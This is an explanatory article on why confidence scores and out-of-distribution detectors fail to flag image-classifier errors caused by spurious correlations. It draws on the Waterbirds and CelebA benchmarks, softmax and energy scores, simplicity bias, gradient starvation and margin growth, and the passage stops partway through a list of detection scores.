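# Why confidence scores and out-of-distribution detectors miss errors caused by spurious correlations

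## What are spurious correlations, confidence scores and out-of-distribution detectors?

An image classifier learns from labelled examples to sort pictures into a fixed set of classes. A spurious correlation is a pattern in those examples that helps predict the class but is not part of what the class means. Most photographs of gulls and pelicans contain water, so water predicts the label "waterbird" well, although water does not make anything a bird. Classifiers often rely on such patterns because ordinary training favours any feature that predicts the label. Engineers add confidence scores and out-of-distribution detectors to a classifier to flag untrustworthy predictions. When a spurious correlation causes an error, the misleading feature can also raise the score that should have flagged the error.

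Suppose a classifier that labels photographs as "waterbird" or "landbird" has learned to recognise waterbirds mainly by the water around them. If it is given a photograph of an empty lake, neither label is correct and it should decline to answer. But it can only choose between the two labels, and it may choose "waterbird" with high probability because of the water. A photograph of a pelican in a bamboo forest does have a correct label, "waterbird", but the classifier may get it wrong because it treats the forest as evidence for "landbird".

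### Core features, spurious features and groups

A core feature makes the input a member of its class: the shape of the beak and claws, say. A spurious feature goes along with the label in the training data but does not help to define the class. In the bird example it is the background. Ming, Yin and Li (2021), in *On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, express the idea as a small model of how an image comes about:

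x = τ(c, s)

Here c stands for the core features, s for the spurious ones, and τ for whatever process turns them into the pixels x. Their own terms are "invariant" and "environmental" features, and other papers write "semantic" and "nuisance". The classifier receives only x, and nothing in the pixels marks which are core and which are spurious. The division depends on the task. For a program that sorts landscapes, the lake would be the core feature and the pelican the spurious one.

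A group is the set of all examples that share one label and one value of the spurious feature. For example, two kinds of bird and two backgrounds give four groups: waterbirds on water, waterbirds on land, landbirds on land and landbirds on water. A group is a majority group if its label and its value of the spurious feature usually occur together in training, and a minority group otherwise. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, also apply this grouping to a language task in which a model must decide whether one sentence contradicts another. Crowd workers often used words such as "never" and "nobody" when writing the contradicting sentences, so negation words became a spurious feature of the label "contradiction".

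Standard training, or empirical risk minimisation, picks the model parameters θ that give the lowest average loss over the n training examples:

(1/n) · Σ loss(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ)

The loss measures how far the model's output for example xᵢ is from its label yᵢ. Every example has the same weight, so a group with one per cent of the examples contributes one per cent of the weight. Average accuracy also weights every example equally, so researchers who study spurious correlations report worst-group accuracy as well, which is the model's lowest accuracy on any group. Training methods that aim to raise worst-group accuracy instead of the average are called group-robust training.

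### The Waterbirds and CelebA benchmarks

Two image datasets appear in most of the research. Sagawa and colleagues made one of them, Waterbirds, by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. The bird photographs come from Caltech-UCSD Birds, which also provides each bird's species and the outline mask used to cut it out. The backgrounds come from Places, a collection of scenes, and show either water (ocean or natural lake) or land (bamboo forest or broadleaf forest). The label "waterbird" covers seabirds such as albatrosses, gulls, pelicans and puffins, and waterfowl such as mallards and grebes; every other species counts as a landbird. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds are on water and 95% of the landbirds are on land.

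CelebA needed no cutting and pasting. It is a large collection of celebrity portraits with annotations for many attributes, and Sagawa and colleagues took hair colour, blond or not, as the label and gender as the spurious feature. The correlation was already in the photographs. Luo, Zhao and Liu (2026), in *SAGE*, a paper about generating extra images for rare groups, list how many images each group has in both datasets:

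| Group | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Waterbirds** | | | |
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 467 | 2,255 |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 466 | 2,255 |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 133 | 642 |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 133 | 642 |
| All | 4,795 | 1,199 | 5,794 |
| **CelebA** | | | |
| Woman with other hair | 71,629 | 8,535 | 9,767 |
| Man with other hair | 66,874 | 8,276 | 7,535 |
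| Woman with blond hair | 22,880 | 2,874 | 2,480 |
| Man with blond hair | 1,387 | 182 | 180 |
| All | 162,770 | 19,867 | 19,962 |

In the Waterbirds validation and test sets, unlike the training set, each kind of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds, because 5% of a small dataset would be too few images to measure accuracy on the rare groups. Average accuracy therefore depends on how the groups are weighted. A classifier that ignores the bird and uses only the background gets every majority image right and every minority image wrong, so its worst-group accuracy is zero. Its average accuracy over the test images is 50%. Sagawa and colleagues instead weight each group's test accuracy by that group's share of the training set, which gives the same classifier an average accuracy of 95%.

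Few real projects have a balanced validation set. A validation set drawn at random from the training data has the same skew, with about 12 waterbirds on land in every thousand images. Sagawa and colleagues point out that choosing a model's settings by worst-group accuracy would then probably be harder and noisier.

In CelebA, the correlation between gender and blond hair is lopsided. Women make up 94% of the blond people in the training set, but only 52% of the people who are not blond. Blond men are therefore the only rare group, and both Luo and colleagues and Kim, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-Source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, treat them as the sole minority group. A model can learn from gender that a man is almost certainly not blond, since only 2% of the men in the training set are. Gender alone would never justify the answer "blond",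 because three quarters of the women are not blond either.

Researchers also vary these setups, so two papers may use the same dataset name for different tasks. Ming and colleagues build versions of Waterbirds in which 50%, 70% or 90% of birds appear on their usual background; at 50%, the background gives no information about the type of bird. Their CelebA task is to identify grey hair instead of blond hair. The spurious correlation is between grey hair and being male, and 82.9% of the images with grey hair show men.

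### Logits, softmax and confidence

The last layer of a classifier outputs one number for each class. These numbers are the logits, and a larger logit means more evidence for that class. The softmax function converts them into probabilities. With logits f₁ to f_K for K classes, the probability of class k is

p(k) = exp(f_k) / [exp(f₁) + … + exp(f_K)]

and the confidence of the model is the largest of these probabilities. If the logits for waterbird and landbird are 4 and 1, the probabilities are about 95% and 5%, and the confidence is 95%.

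Softmax probabilities must add up to one over the known classes, so softmax cannot assign any probability to "none of these", and with two classes the confidence cannot fall below 50%. Softmax also ignores the overall size of the logits and uses only the differences between them. Logits of 1 and −2 give the same 95% confidence as logits of 4 and 1, although the total evidence is much weaker for the first pair.

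A confidence score can be used to separate a model's wrong predictions from its right ones on ordinary test data, or to separate ordinary test data from inputs of a different kind. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) tested both uses. According to *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), this paper coined the term "out-of-distribution detection", and the score it tested, the maximum softmax probability, remained a baseline that was not trivial for later methods to beat.

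Hendrycks and Gimpel also warn that the probability is misleading when taken at face value. A score may rank inputs usefully, with most doubtful cases below clear ones, even though its values are all too high. A model whose confidence values match its accuracy is called calibrated. About 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence are right, and likewise at every other level.

### Detectors, AUROC and FPR95

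An out-of-distribution (OOD) input belongs to none of the classes the model was trained on. An OOD detector computes a score S(x) for each input x and compares it with a threshold λ. It accepts x as familiar if S(x) ≥ λ and rejects it otherwise. According to Ming and colleagues, λ is usually set so that the detector accepts a high fraction, typically 95%, of in-distribution data, meaning data of the kind the model was trained on.

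Detectors differ in where the score comes from. An output-based detector computes it from the logits or the probabilities. Confidence is the simplest such score. Another is the energy score, the logarithm of the sum of the exponentiated logits, which keeps information about the logits' overall size that softmax discards. For example, logits of 4 and 1 give an energy score of about 4.05, and logits of 1 and −2 give about 1.05, although softmax gives both pairs the same probabilities. A feature-based detector uses the internal representation, the list of numbers that the network computes from the image before the logits. It measures how far this representation is from those of the training images, for example by the distance to the centre of the nearest class.

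Papers often measure detector quality with AUROC and FPR95. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a random in-distribution input gets a higher score than a random OOD input. It needs no threshold, and 50% is equivalent to guessing while 100% is perfect separation. FPR95, the false positive rate at 95% true positives, is the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts when its threshold accepts 95% of in-distribution inputs. "Positives" here are inputs that the detector accepts as familiar, so a lower FPR95 is better.

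A made-up example shows how the two work. Of twenty photographs of birds, ten get a confidence of 0.95, eight get 0.85, one gets 0.70 and one gets 0.55. Five photographs of empty lakes get 0.98, 0.90, 0.75, 0.65 and 0.60.

- For FPR95, the threshold must accept 19 of the 20 birds, which puts it at 0.70. Three of the five lakes score at least that much, so FPR95 is 60%.
- For AUROC, compare every bird with every lake, which makes 100 pairs. No bird scores higher than the lake at 0.98, ten birds beat the lake at 0.90, 18 beat the one at 0.75, and 19 beat each of the last two. The bird wins 66 pairs out of 100, so AUROC is 66%.

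If the score of just one bird falls from 0.70 to 0.58, the threshold has to drop to 0.58 as well. All five lakes then pass, and FPR95 jumps to 100%, while AUROC only slips to 64%. FPR95 thus depends heavily on the few in-distribution images with the lowest scores, and on a small test set it can vary a lot between training runs.

### Two ways in which the correlation can break

The empty lake and the pelican in the forest both break the link between water and waterbirds. The pelican is a minority-group input because it belongs to the class but appears without the usual background. Ming and colleagues introduced the term "spurious OOD input" for cases like the lake, where the background appears without the class. They contrast it with a non-spurious OOD input, such as a cat indoors, which has neither the core features nor the spurious ones.

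| Input | Core feature | Background | Right response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pelican on a lake | Waterbird | Water | "Waterbird" |
| Pelican in a forest | Waterbird | Land | "Waterbird", or at least low confidence |
| Empty lake | None | Water | Reject |
| Cat indoors | None | Neither water nor land | Reject |

Ming and colleagues test spurious OOD inputs using landscapes from Places for the bird classifier and photographs of bald men for the hair-colour classifier, since a bald man has the spurious feature but no hair colour to classify. Their non-spurious test images include house numbers and unrelated scenes. *Spurious-Aware Prototype Refinement for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the same distinction with three classes, where dogs mostly appear on grass, foxes among autumn leaves and wolves in snow. A cat on grass is a spurious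 OOD input, while a cat on a laptop is a non-spurious one.

The terms are easy to confuse because many papers also use "out-of-distribution generalisation" to mean performance on minority groups. Kim and colleagues, for instance, use the phrase for a test on waterbirds with a land background. Ming and colleagues distinguish generalisation, which means choosing the right class in an unfamiliar setting, from OOD detection, which means identifying inputs for which no class is right. A classifier could name every bird correctly on any background and still need a way to reject a photo of a lake with no bird.

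Catching errors and detecting OOD inputs can require opposite confidence scores for the same image. If the classifier calls the pelican in the forest a landbird, the score should be low to flag the mistake, but high for OOD detection, because the picture does show one of the two classes and the detector should accept it. A low score on minority-group images therefore counts in a method's favour in error-detection experiments and against it in OOD-detection experiments.

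Both kinds of input matter to any system that hands a decision to a person when the model is unsure. In this arrangement, usually called selective classification, the model predicts when its confidence passes a threshold and abstains otherwise. Zohrabi and colleagues mention healthcare and autonomous driving as fields where overconfident predictions on unfamiliar data could do serious harm. A wildlife survey, for example, might sort camera images automatically and send each one with a confidence below 90% to a biologist. If the model labels the pelican in the forest "landbird" at 97%, the biologist never sees the picture and the survey misses a pelican. If it labels the empty lake "waterbird" at 97%, the survey records a bird that was not there. The operators could raise the threshold to 98%, but the biologist would then also have to check every easy, correctly sorted image that scored below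 98%, which defeats the purpose of sorting by machine.

The operators would also have trouble finding the problem when they choose the threshold. If they tune it on held-out images with the same mix as the Waterbirds training set, only about one image in 86 will show a waterbird on land, and none will show an empty lake.

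## Why is a classifier that relies on a spurious feature confident when it is wrong?

A classifier adds up the evidence from every feature it uses, so strong evidence from a spurious feature can outweigh the evidence from the core feature and give the wrong class a probability near 100%. The training data justify part of this confidence, because the spurious feature did predict the label there. The rest comes from the training procedure, which favours features that are easy to fit and keeps enlarging the logits after the model classifies every training image correctly.

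### How the evidence adds up

Let the label y be +1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird, with both equally common. Suppose the classifier receives two numbers, z_core for the shape of the bird and z_spurious for the background. The log-odds L of "waterbird" are the natural logarithm of the ratio of its probability to that of "landbird". The confidence in the favoured class is 1/(1 + exp(−|L|)), which is 50% when L is zero. In a two-class softmax, L is the waterbird logit minus the landbird logit.

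If the two features are independent of each other within each class, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by one likelihood ratio per feature. The logarithm turns this product into a sum:

L = log [p(z_core | +1) / p(z_core | −1)] + log [p(z_spurious | +1) / p(z_spurious | −1)]

The classifier's confidence depends only on the sum of its features' contributions, not on whether they favor the same class. Contributions of +2 and −8 sum to −6, as do two contributions of −3, so both pairs give the same confidence.

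Ming and colleagues derive the best weights for features with a normal (Gaussian) distribution. Suppose a feature has mean μ for waterbirds and −μ for landbirds, with variance σ² in both classes. Its term in the sum is then

[(z + μ)² − (z − μ)²] / (2σ²) = (2μ/σ²) · z

so the optimal linear classifier puts a weight of 2μ/σ² on it. The weight grows as the feature separates the classes more cleanly, whether or not the feature helps to define them. When the inputs are mixtures of several features, the same derivation gives the weights in matrix form, 2Σ⁻¹μ, where Σ is the covariance matrix. Unequal class frequencies only add a constant.

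Take μ_core = 1, μ_spurious = 2 and both variances equal to 1. The log-odds are then 2·z_core + 4·z_spurious.

| Input | Core term | Spurious term | Log-odds | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical waterbird on water (1, 2) | +2 | +8 | +10 | "Waterbird", 99.995% |
| Typical waterbird on land (1, −2) | +2 | −8 | −6 | "Landbird", 99.75% |
| Either bird, using the core feature alone | +2 | None | +2 | "Waterbird", 88% |

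The bird looks the same in all three rows. A classifier that also uses the background is more confident in its wrong answer than one that uses only the shape would be in the right answer. Ming and colleagues prove that, for spurious OOD inputs, the sum can also be high without any core signal.

### Confidence that the training data justify

In this example, the shape alone would classify 84% of the training distribution correctly, the background alone 97.7%, and the two together 98.7%. A procedure that minimises the average loss will therefore tend to use the background. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves a related trade-off for regression, in which relying on a spurious feature can lower the test loss as long as the test data resemble the training data.

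The 99.75% figure, however, depends on an unrealistic detail of the Gaussian model. A background value of −2 is four standard deviations below the mean for waterbirds, so only about three waterbirds in 100,000 would have one that low. In the Waterbirds training set, 5% of the birds are exceptions, so even an unmistakable land background can only make the odds 95 to 5 against "waterbird", a log-odds of −2.94 instead of −8. Adding the +2 from the shape gives −0.94, or "landbird" with 72% confidence.

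A confidence of 72% would be correct for the training distribution, since 72% of the birds with those two values would be landbirds. The classifier would still be wrong about the pelican in the forest, but the picture would go to the biologist because 72% is below the wildlife survey's 90% threshold.

When the core feature is clear, the training data give a model no reason to use the spurious one. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* that this is true of Waterbirds and CelebA, where the bird's body and the hair colour determine the label. A model that matched the training distribution perfectly would ignore background in Waterbirds and gender in CelebA. Noise in the core feature can thus justify some wrong confidence, but networks trained on these datasets rely on the spurious feature far more than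 the data require.

### Why training settles on the easier feature

One proposed reason is simplicity bias, the tendency of standard training to find simple models. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) measure a feature's simplicity by counting how many straight pieces a decision boundary needs to classify as well as possible using that feature alone. The boundary needs one piece if a single cut-off separates the classes, and four if the classes alternate in five bands along the feature.

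Researchers built a dataset with one single-cut feature and 49 five-band features, each of which predicted the label perfectly. They trained several kinds of network on it, then tested which features the networks used by shuffling a feature's values between examples to break its link with the label. Shuffling the single-cut feature reduced accuracy to chance, while shuffling all 49 five-band features changed neither the predictions nor the distribution of the logits. The networks were able to learn the five-band features, since they reached 100% accuracy with them when the researchers removed the single-cut feature.

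A second dataset used real images, each with a handwritten digit on top and a photograph below. Zero was always above a car and one was always above a truck. Four standard image networks reached 100% accuracy using only the digit. When Shah and colleagues shuffled the photographs, so that many zeros were above trucks, the logits stayed essentially the same. Yet one of these networks, GoogLeNet, told cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy when trained on the photographs alone.

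In the second experiment, the digit and the photograph were both nearly perfect guides to the label during training, so a conflict between them should make the model less confident. It does not, because the photograph has no influence on the model's logits. Shah and colleagues list unreliable confidence as one of the pitfalls of simplicity bias, and they warn that detectors based on logits or softmax probabilities may fail for the same reason. Averaging several independently trained networks did not help, because every network ignored the complex features.

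Networks can rely on a simple feature even when a complex one predicts the labels better. In another experiment, the simple feature could predict at most 95% of the labels, while each complex feature could predict all of them. The networks still reached only about 95% accuracy on test data, even after a wide search over training settings.

These results come from datasets built to contain a simple and a complex feature. Shah and colleagues only hypothesize that spurious features in ordinary photographs tend to be the simple ones. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) say that researchers use such semi-synthetic data because there is no general definition of a feature. They supply a definition and establish the bias under it, but only for networks with a single hidden layer.

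### How one feature slows the learning of another

Gradient descent trains a network by repeatedly changing its weights in the direction that most reduces the loss. With cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, the influence of a single example on the weights is proportional to one minus the probability that the model gives to the correct label. At the start of training, when the model gives that label a probability of 50%, this factor is 0.5. Once the model has learned to use the background and labels a waterbird on water correctly with 99% probability, the factor is 0.01. The picture still shows a beak and webbed feet, but it now moves the weights towards using them only a fiftieth as strongly.

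*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term "gradient starvation" for a case of this effect in which frequent features slow the learning of rare ones. In *Gradient Starvation*, Pezeshki and colleagues (2020) defined it more generally, so that one feature starves another if strengthening the first reduces the trained network's response to the second. They prove that this happens for two coupled features of unequal strength. The proof covers two-class problems and networks so wide that their output is nearly a linear function of their weights.

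In a small experiment, Pezeshki and colleagues trained a network with 500 hidden units on two classes of points in a plane. When no straight line could separate the classes, the network used both coordinates. When a slight shift opened a narrow gap between the classes, it used only the horizontal coordinate and still reached a loss near zero. Longer training, dropout, weight decay and a different optimiser did not make it use the vertical coordinate again. The network was very confident even though its decision boundary ran close to the data points.

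Gradient starvation can only partly explain what happens on Waterbirds. A rule based on background misclassifies the 240 training images in the minority groups, so their gradients stay large, and nothing in the mechanism described so far prevents the network from learning about shape from them.

### Memorising the exceptions

A large network can fit those 240 images without learning a general rule for shape. It can use incidental details that identify individual images, such as a particular branch or patch of noise. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) call this memorisation in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, a study of overparameterised models, which are large enough to fit every training example.

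Such a model can fit the data in many ways, and training determines which one it reaches. Sagawa and colleagues base their analysis on gradient descent's known tendency to find solutions with small weights. Each memorised example needs some extra weight, so this tendency favours solutions that memorise fewer examples. A model that relies on the background must memorise the minority images, while one that relies on a noisy core feature must memorise every image, from any group, in which that feature is misleading. If the bird's shape, as the model can read it, were misleading in 10% of the Waterbirds training set, the model would have to memorise about 480 images, twice as many as if it relied on the background.

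Experiments by Sagawa and colleagues fit this account. They trained networks of increasing width on CelebA with a loss that gave all four groups equal total weight. The narrowest network misclassified 25.6% of its worst test group. Networks wide enough to fit the whole training set misclassified more than 60% of theirs, although their average error was lower. On artificial data, the harm from size disappeared when they replaced the spurious feature with noise. With standard training instead of the reweighted loss, worst-group error was high for small and large models alike.

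Memorisation also hides the problem from anyone who looks only at the training set. The model can be right and confident about a training image of a waterbird on land because it has memorised that image. A new image of a waterbird on land lacks the memorised details, so those details cannot offset the evidence from the background.

### Why a perfect core feature does not prevent this

The argument from memorisation assumes that the core feature is noisy. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) examines the case where the core feature predicts the label perfectly and a linear classifier could use it. The paper starts from the puzzling result that, on a problem with just four points, one for each combination of bird and background, the max-margin classifier ignores the background completely. The margin of an example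 is the log-odds in favour of its correct label, and the max-margin classifier is the one with the smallest weights that gives every training example a margin of at least 1. Under standard conditions, gradient descent on separable data approaches this classifier if it runs for long enough.

Real images differ from the four points because birds vary. Nagarajan and colleagues observed that a classifier using only the core features needs larger weights as the number of training images grows, perhaps because larger samples contain more hard cases. Fitting the few minority images with core features therefore takes much smaller weights than fitting all the images that way. The classifier can keep its weights smaller by using the background for the majority images and core features tuned to the minority for the rest. They call this imbalance a geometric skew.

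Let r be the size of the core weights needed for the minority divided by the size needed for everyone. With a background feature of +1 or −1, Nagarajan and colleagues prove that the max-margin classifier gives it a weight between

1 − 2√r and 1/r − 1

If r is 0.04, the weight is at least 0.6. Changing the background of a majority image then lowers its margin by at least 1.2, so a margin of 1 falls to −0.2 or below and the classifier gets the image wrong. If r is close to 1, as with balanced groups, the upper limit keeps the weight close to zero.

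Puli and colleagues found the same failure in a linear model that should have been less able to memorize its training data, because it had fewer parameters than training examples. The model had 300 inputs and 1,000 training examples. One input was the label itself, another was a spurious feature that agreed with the label 90% of the time but had ten times the scale, and the rest were noise. Standard training reached 100% training accuracy. On test data where the spurious feature disagreed with the label 90% of the time, accuracy stayed below 40%, even after 50,000 passes over the training data.

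Because the spurious feature has a large scale, a small weight on it is enough to give the majority examples a wide margin. The model then uses the noise inputs to fit the minority examples. Puli and colleagues prove that, with a small enough minority, a large enough scale and enough noise inputs, the max-margin classifier depends more on the spurious feature than on the core feature, even though the core feature predicts the label perfectly. The classifier then does worse than guessing on new minority examples.

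This result also limits what simplicity bias can explain, because both features in the experiment are linear and therefore equally simple when simplicity is measured by the number of pieces in the decision boundary. Puli and colleagues further argue that simplicity bias describes early training and does not explain why the model still fails to learn a more predictive feature later. Both accounts can be right, since how easily a model fits a feature can depend on the shape of the boundary in one dataset and on the size of the signal in another.

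### Why the wrong answers become more confident

A model that relies on the background need not be extremely confident. In the earlier example with 5% exceptions, the justified confidence in the wrong class was 72%. Cross-entropy can push it much higher. For an example with margin m, the loss in a two-class task is

log(1 + exp(−m))

which gets smaller as m grows but never reaches zero. Once the model classifies every training example correctly, multiplying all its weights by a number above 1 lowers the loss on each of them. Gradient descent therefore keeps enlarging the weights. In the experiment of Puli and colleagues the training loss fell to around 10⁻⁹, which corresponds to log-odds of about 21 for a typical example.

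The larger weights also multiply the log-odds on new images, including those the classifier gets wrong. If training multiplies all log-odds by five, the log-odds for the waterbird on land go from −0.94 to −4.7. The confidence in "landbird" then rises from 72% to 99%, even though the predicted class and the evidence in the image are the same.

Large margins also make early reliance on the background hard to undo. If a share p of the training examples have the usual background, the first steps of gradient descent move the background's weight in proportion to 2p − 1, which is 0.9 for p = 0.95, close to the maximum of 1. Later steps could remove the unneeded weight, but by then most examples have large margins and therefore hardly any gradient. Nagarajan and colleagues prove that the background's share of the output shrinks only like 1/ln t, where t is the training time, so going from a thousand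 steps to a million halves it.

They call this a statistical skew and tested it separately from the geometric one. They started with images that had a spurious mark, which agreed with the label in half of the images and disagreed in the other half. They then duplicated the agreeing half until it outnumbered the other ten to one. Copies add no distinct images, so the max-margin classifier stays the same. But networks trained on the duplicated data relied more on the mark, both for handwritten digits and for small photographs.

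If growing margins are part of the problem, a loss that discourages them should help. Pezeshki and colleagues add a penalty on the squared logits, called spectral decoupling. Puli and colleagues tested this penalty and three other losses that favour a moderate, equal margin on all examples. For their linear task, with fewer input dimensions than examples, they prove that a classifier with exactly equal margins can use only the core feature, because using the background would raise the margin of one group and lower that of another.

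On Waterbirds, the four losses raised worst-group accuracy from 70.8% to between 75.9% and 80.5%. On CelebA, they raised it from 72.8% to between 79.4% and 82.8%, but the size of that gain is uncertain because the standard model's result varied by 9.4 points over only two training runs. Pezeshki and colleagues think the penalty works because it lets features develop independently, but Puli and colleagues credit the equal margins and show that the penalty also works in a linear task that violates an assumption of the starvation theory.

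### Measurements of the confidence itself

Pezeshki and colleagues measured this confidence most directly, using a coloured version of the MNIST handwritten digits. The task was to separate the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. Colour agreed with the label 90% of the time in one part of the training data and 80% in another, but only 10% of the time in the test data. They also removed the digits from test images and left only the colour. They recorded the entropy of the predictions, which is zero when the model puts all its probability on one class.

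| Model | Accuracy, colour only | Entropy, colour only | Accuracy, colour and digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 9.4% | 0.00 | 23.9% |
| Spectral decoupling | 9.4% | 0.41 | 67.2% |

Both models had learned the colour rule, and both were wrong on nine out of ten colour-only images. The standard model was almost certain about all of them. If the two parts of the training data were the same size, colour agreed with the label 85% of the time, which would justify 85% confidence, or an entropy of 0.42 nats. The training data therefore justified considerable confidence in colour, and standard training raised it to near certainty. The model trained with spectral decoupling was less confident in colour, so the digit's shape could determine the answer when the digit was also present.

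The experiment has two limitations. Pezeshki and colleagues tuned every method's settings using the test environment, which a real project would not have. Also, an image with colour but no digit is more like the empty lake than the pelican in the forest.

The evidence is less direct for the natural minority groups. Sagawa and colleagues report error rates on blond men and on waterbirds on land, which treat a mistake made with 51% confidence the same as one made with 99%. Puli and colleagues plot the average loss for each group in CelebA, which rises when a model makes more errors and when it is more confident in them. Their best standard model had a loss of about 0.4 in every group, which means it typically gave the correct label a probability of 67%. It was trained with a high learning rate and strong weight decay, which seem to have kept the margins from growing. With a lower learning rate,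 the loss was higher in the minority groups than in the majority, and worst-group accuracy was 20 points lower. None of these figures gives the share of errors on blond men or on waterbirds on land that would pass a 90% confidence threshold.

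## Do out-of-distribution detectors notice an input that has the spurious feature but no class signal?

Detectors usually miss such inputs. Ming and colleagues trained networks to tell waterbirds from landbirds and set a detector to accept 95% of bird photographs. When 90% of the training birds had their usual background, the detector accepted 74% of landscapes without a bird, compared with about half of the images of house numbers and unrelated scenes. Every detection score they compared did worse on out-of-distribution inputs that had the spurious feature than on those that didn't. It is less certain how much of the failure the correlation causes, and whether all of the test images really lie outside the classes.

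### Landscapes without birds

Ming and colleagues started with ResNet-18, a common 18-layer image classifier that had already learned general visual features from other photographs. They trained it further on versions of Waterbirds with different correlations r, where r is the share of each kind of bird that appears on its usual background. They trained four networks for each value of r and used the energy score as the detector.

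The spurious OOD inputs were the landscapes from Places. The non-spurious ones came from SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, and from LSUN and iSUN, two collections of scenes. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of FPR95 across the four networks. The last row gives the networks' accuracy on birds.

| Images | r = 0.5 | r = 0.7 | r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landscapes (spurious) | 59.89 ± 12.40 | 74.22 ± 13.12 | 74.39 ± 12.50 |
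| iSUN | 19.69 ± 10.66 | 43.22 ± 12.50 | 57.40 ± 15.54 |
| LSUN | 22.60 ± 12.08 | 43.30 ± 16.66 | 52.68 ± 13.70 |
| SVHN | 15.32 ± 5.05 | 25.53 ± 8.11 | 43.89 ± 23.80 |
| Accuracy on birds | 96.93 ± 0.05 | 96.64 ± 0.06 | 94.67 ± 0.25 |

FPR95 on landscapes rises from 59.89% to 74.39%, with almost all of the increase between r = 0.5 and r = 0.7. AUROC falls from 88.54% to 79.81%. Accuracy on birds falls by only about two points, so an engineer who monitored only accuracy would see little sign of the problem.

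To check that the background was responsible, Ming and colleagues looked at which class the networks chose. On average, the networks labelled 93.9% of the water scenes "waterbird" and 80.7% of the land scenes "landbird". The scenes contain no birds, so these shares are good evidence that the background decided the class. The shares do not show how confident the networks were. The evidence would be stronger if the paper also gave the shares for networks trained at r = 0.5.

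### How much of the failure comes from the correlation

At r = 0.5 the background carries no information about the kind of bird, yet the detector still accepts 60% of the landscapes, so the correlation cannot be the reason. Landscapes have more in common with the training images than house numbers do, because every training image has a landscape behind the bird. An image that shares a background with the training data is therefore hard to detect as out-of-distribution even when the background doesn't predict the label, and a correlation between the two makes it harder.

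The 14.5-point rise on Waterbirds suggests a real effect, but chance could account for much of it. With four runs and a standard deviation of about 12.5 points, each average has a standard error of about 6 points, and the difference between two averages has one of about 9. The networks' accuracy hardly varied between runs, so two networks that recognise birds equally well can differ greatly in how many landscapes their energy scores fail to flag.

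The evidence is firmer on ColorMNIST, where Ming and colleagues put handwritten zeros and ones on coloured backgrounds. Zeros were usually on red or purple, and ones on green or pink. The spurious OOD inputs were other digits on the same four colours. As the share of training digits on their usual colours rose from 50% to 70% to 90%, FPR95 rose from 5.4% to 13.5% to 30.5%. The standard deviations were about 2 points at the first two settings and 10 at the last, so the increase is unlikely to be due to chance.

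On CelebA, the task was to tell grey hair from other hair, and the spurious OOD inputs were bald men. FPR95 barely changed with the strength of the correlation. It was 70.18% when about 70% of the grey-haired people in the training images were men and 71.28% when about 80% were. Ming and colleagues did not lower the correlation further because too few images would have remained. Bald men were still far harder to detect than non-spurious OOD images, 14% of which the detector accepted as in-distribution on average.

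In the Waterbirds table, raising the correlation r from 0.5 to 0.9 increases FPR95 by 14.5 points on landscapes but by about 32 points on the non-spurious images. A stronger correlation seems to make the detector worse overall, including on images without the spurious feature.

The threshold may be part of the reason. FPR95 sets it to accept 95% of the birds, so it depends on the birds with the lowest scores, and a classifier that relies on the background may give a low score to a waterbird on land. Zohrabi and colleagues show this in a toy dataset, where a minority-group example gets lower confidence than a spurious OOD input. If one bird in ten is on the wrong background, the threshold must be low enough to accept at least half of these birds, and it then accepts more house numbers too.

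In *Robustness to Spurious Correlations Improves Semantic Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023), Zhang and Ranganath repeated the experiments independently. They used the same training set size at every correlation strength, which rules out a shortage of data as the cause. They too found that detection was generally worse on spurious OOD inputs, and that output-based scores became worse as the correlation grew. Some of these scores did no better than guessing, and some did worse, tending to rank images with no class signal as more familiar than images that belong to a class.

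Zhang and Ranganath measured an AUROC of 82.1% for the energy score on Waterbirds at r = 0.7, close to the 81.0% that Ming and colleagues reported. Other figures differ more between the two papers. Zhang and Ranganath's CelebA task was to recognise blond hair, while Ming and colleagues used grey hair. Zhang and Ranganath's Waterbirds results also changed with the random seed used to generate the images. Exact percentages from this benchmark are therefore less reliable than the direction of the differences.

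### Five detection scores

Ming and colleagues compared the energy score with four others on the same kind of network. None of the five requires retraining the network. In the formulas below, a higher score S(x) means that the image x looks more familiar, and f and p are again the logits and the softmax probabilities.

**Maximum softmax probability (MSP)** is the confidence itself:

S(x) = max p(k)

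**ODIN** makes two changes to MSP. It divides the logits by a constant T, the temperature, and it first alters the pixels slightly in the direction that raises the highest probability:

S(x) = max softmax(f(x̃)/T)

Here x̃ is the altered image, and the method relies on the alteration affecting familiar images more than unfamiliar ones. With logits of 4 and 1, a temperature of 10 reduces the confidence from 95% to 57%. With only two classes, as in all of these experiments, the temperature cannot change how the detector ranks images, because a larger gap between the two logits gives a higher score at any temperature. Any advantage of ODIN over MSP must therefore come from the altered pixels.

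**The energy score**, unlike MSP, reflects the overall size of the logits:

S(x) = log[exp(f₁) + … + exp(f_K)]

**The Mahalanobis score** is the distance from the internal representation h(x) to the nearest class mean μ_k, with a minus sign so that closer images score higher:

S(x) = −min √[(h(x) − μ_k)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h(x) − μ_k)]

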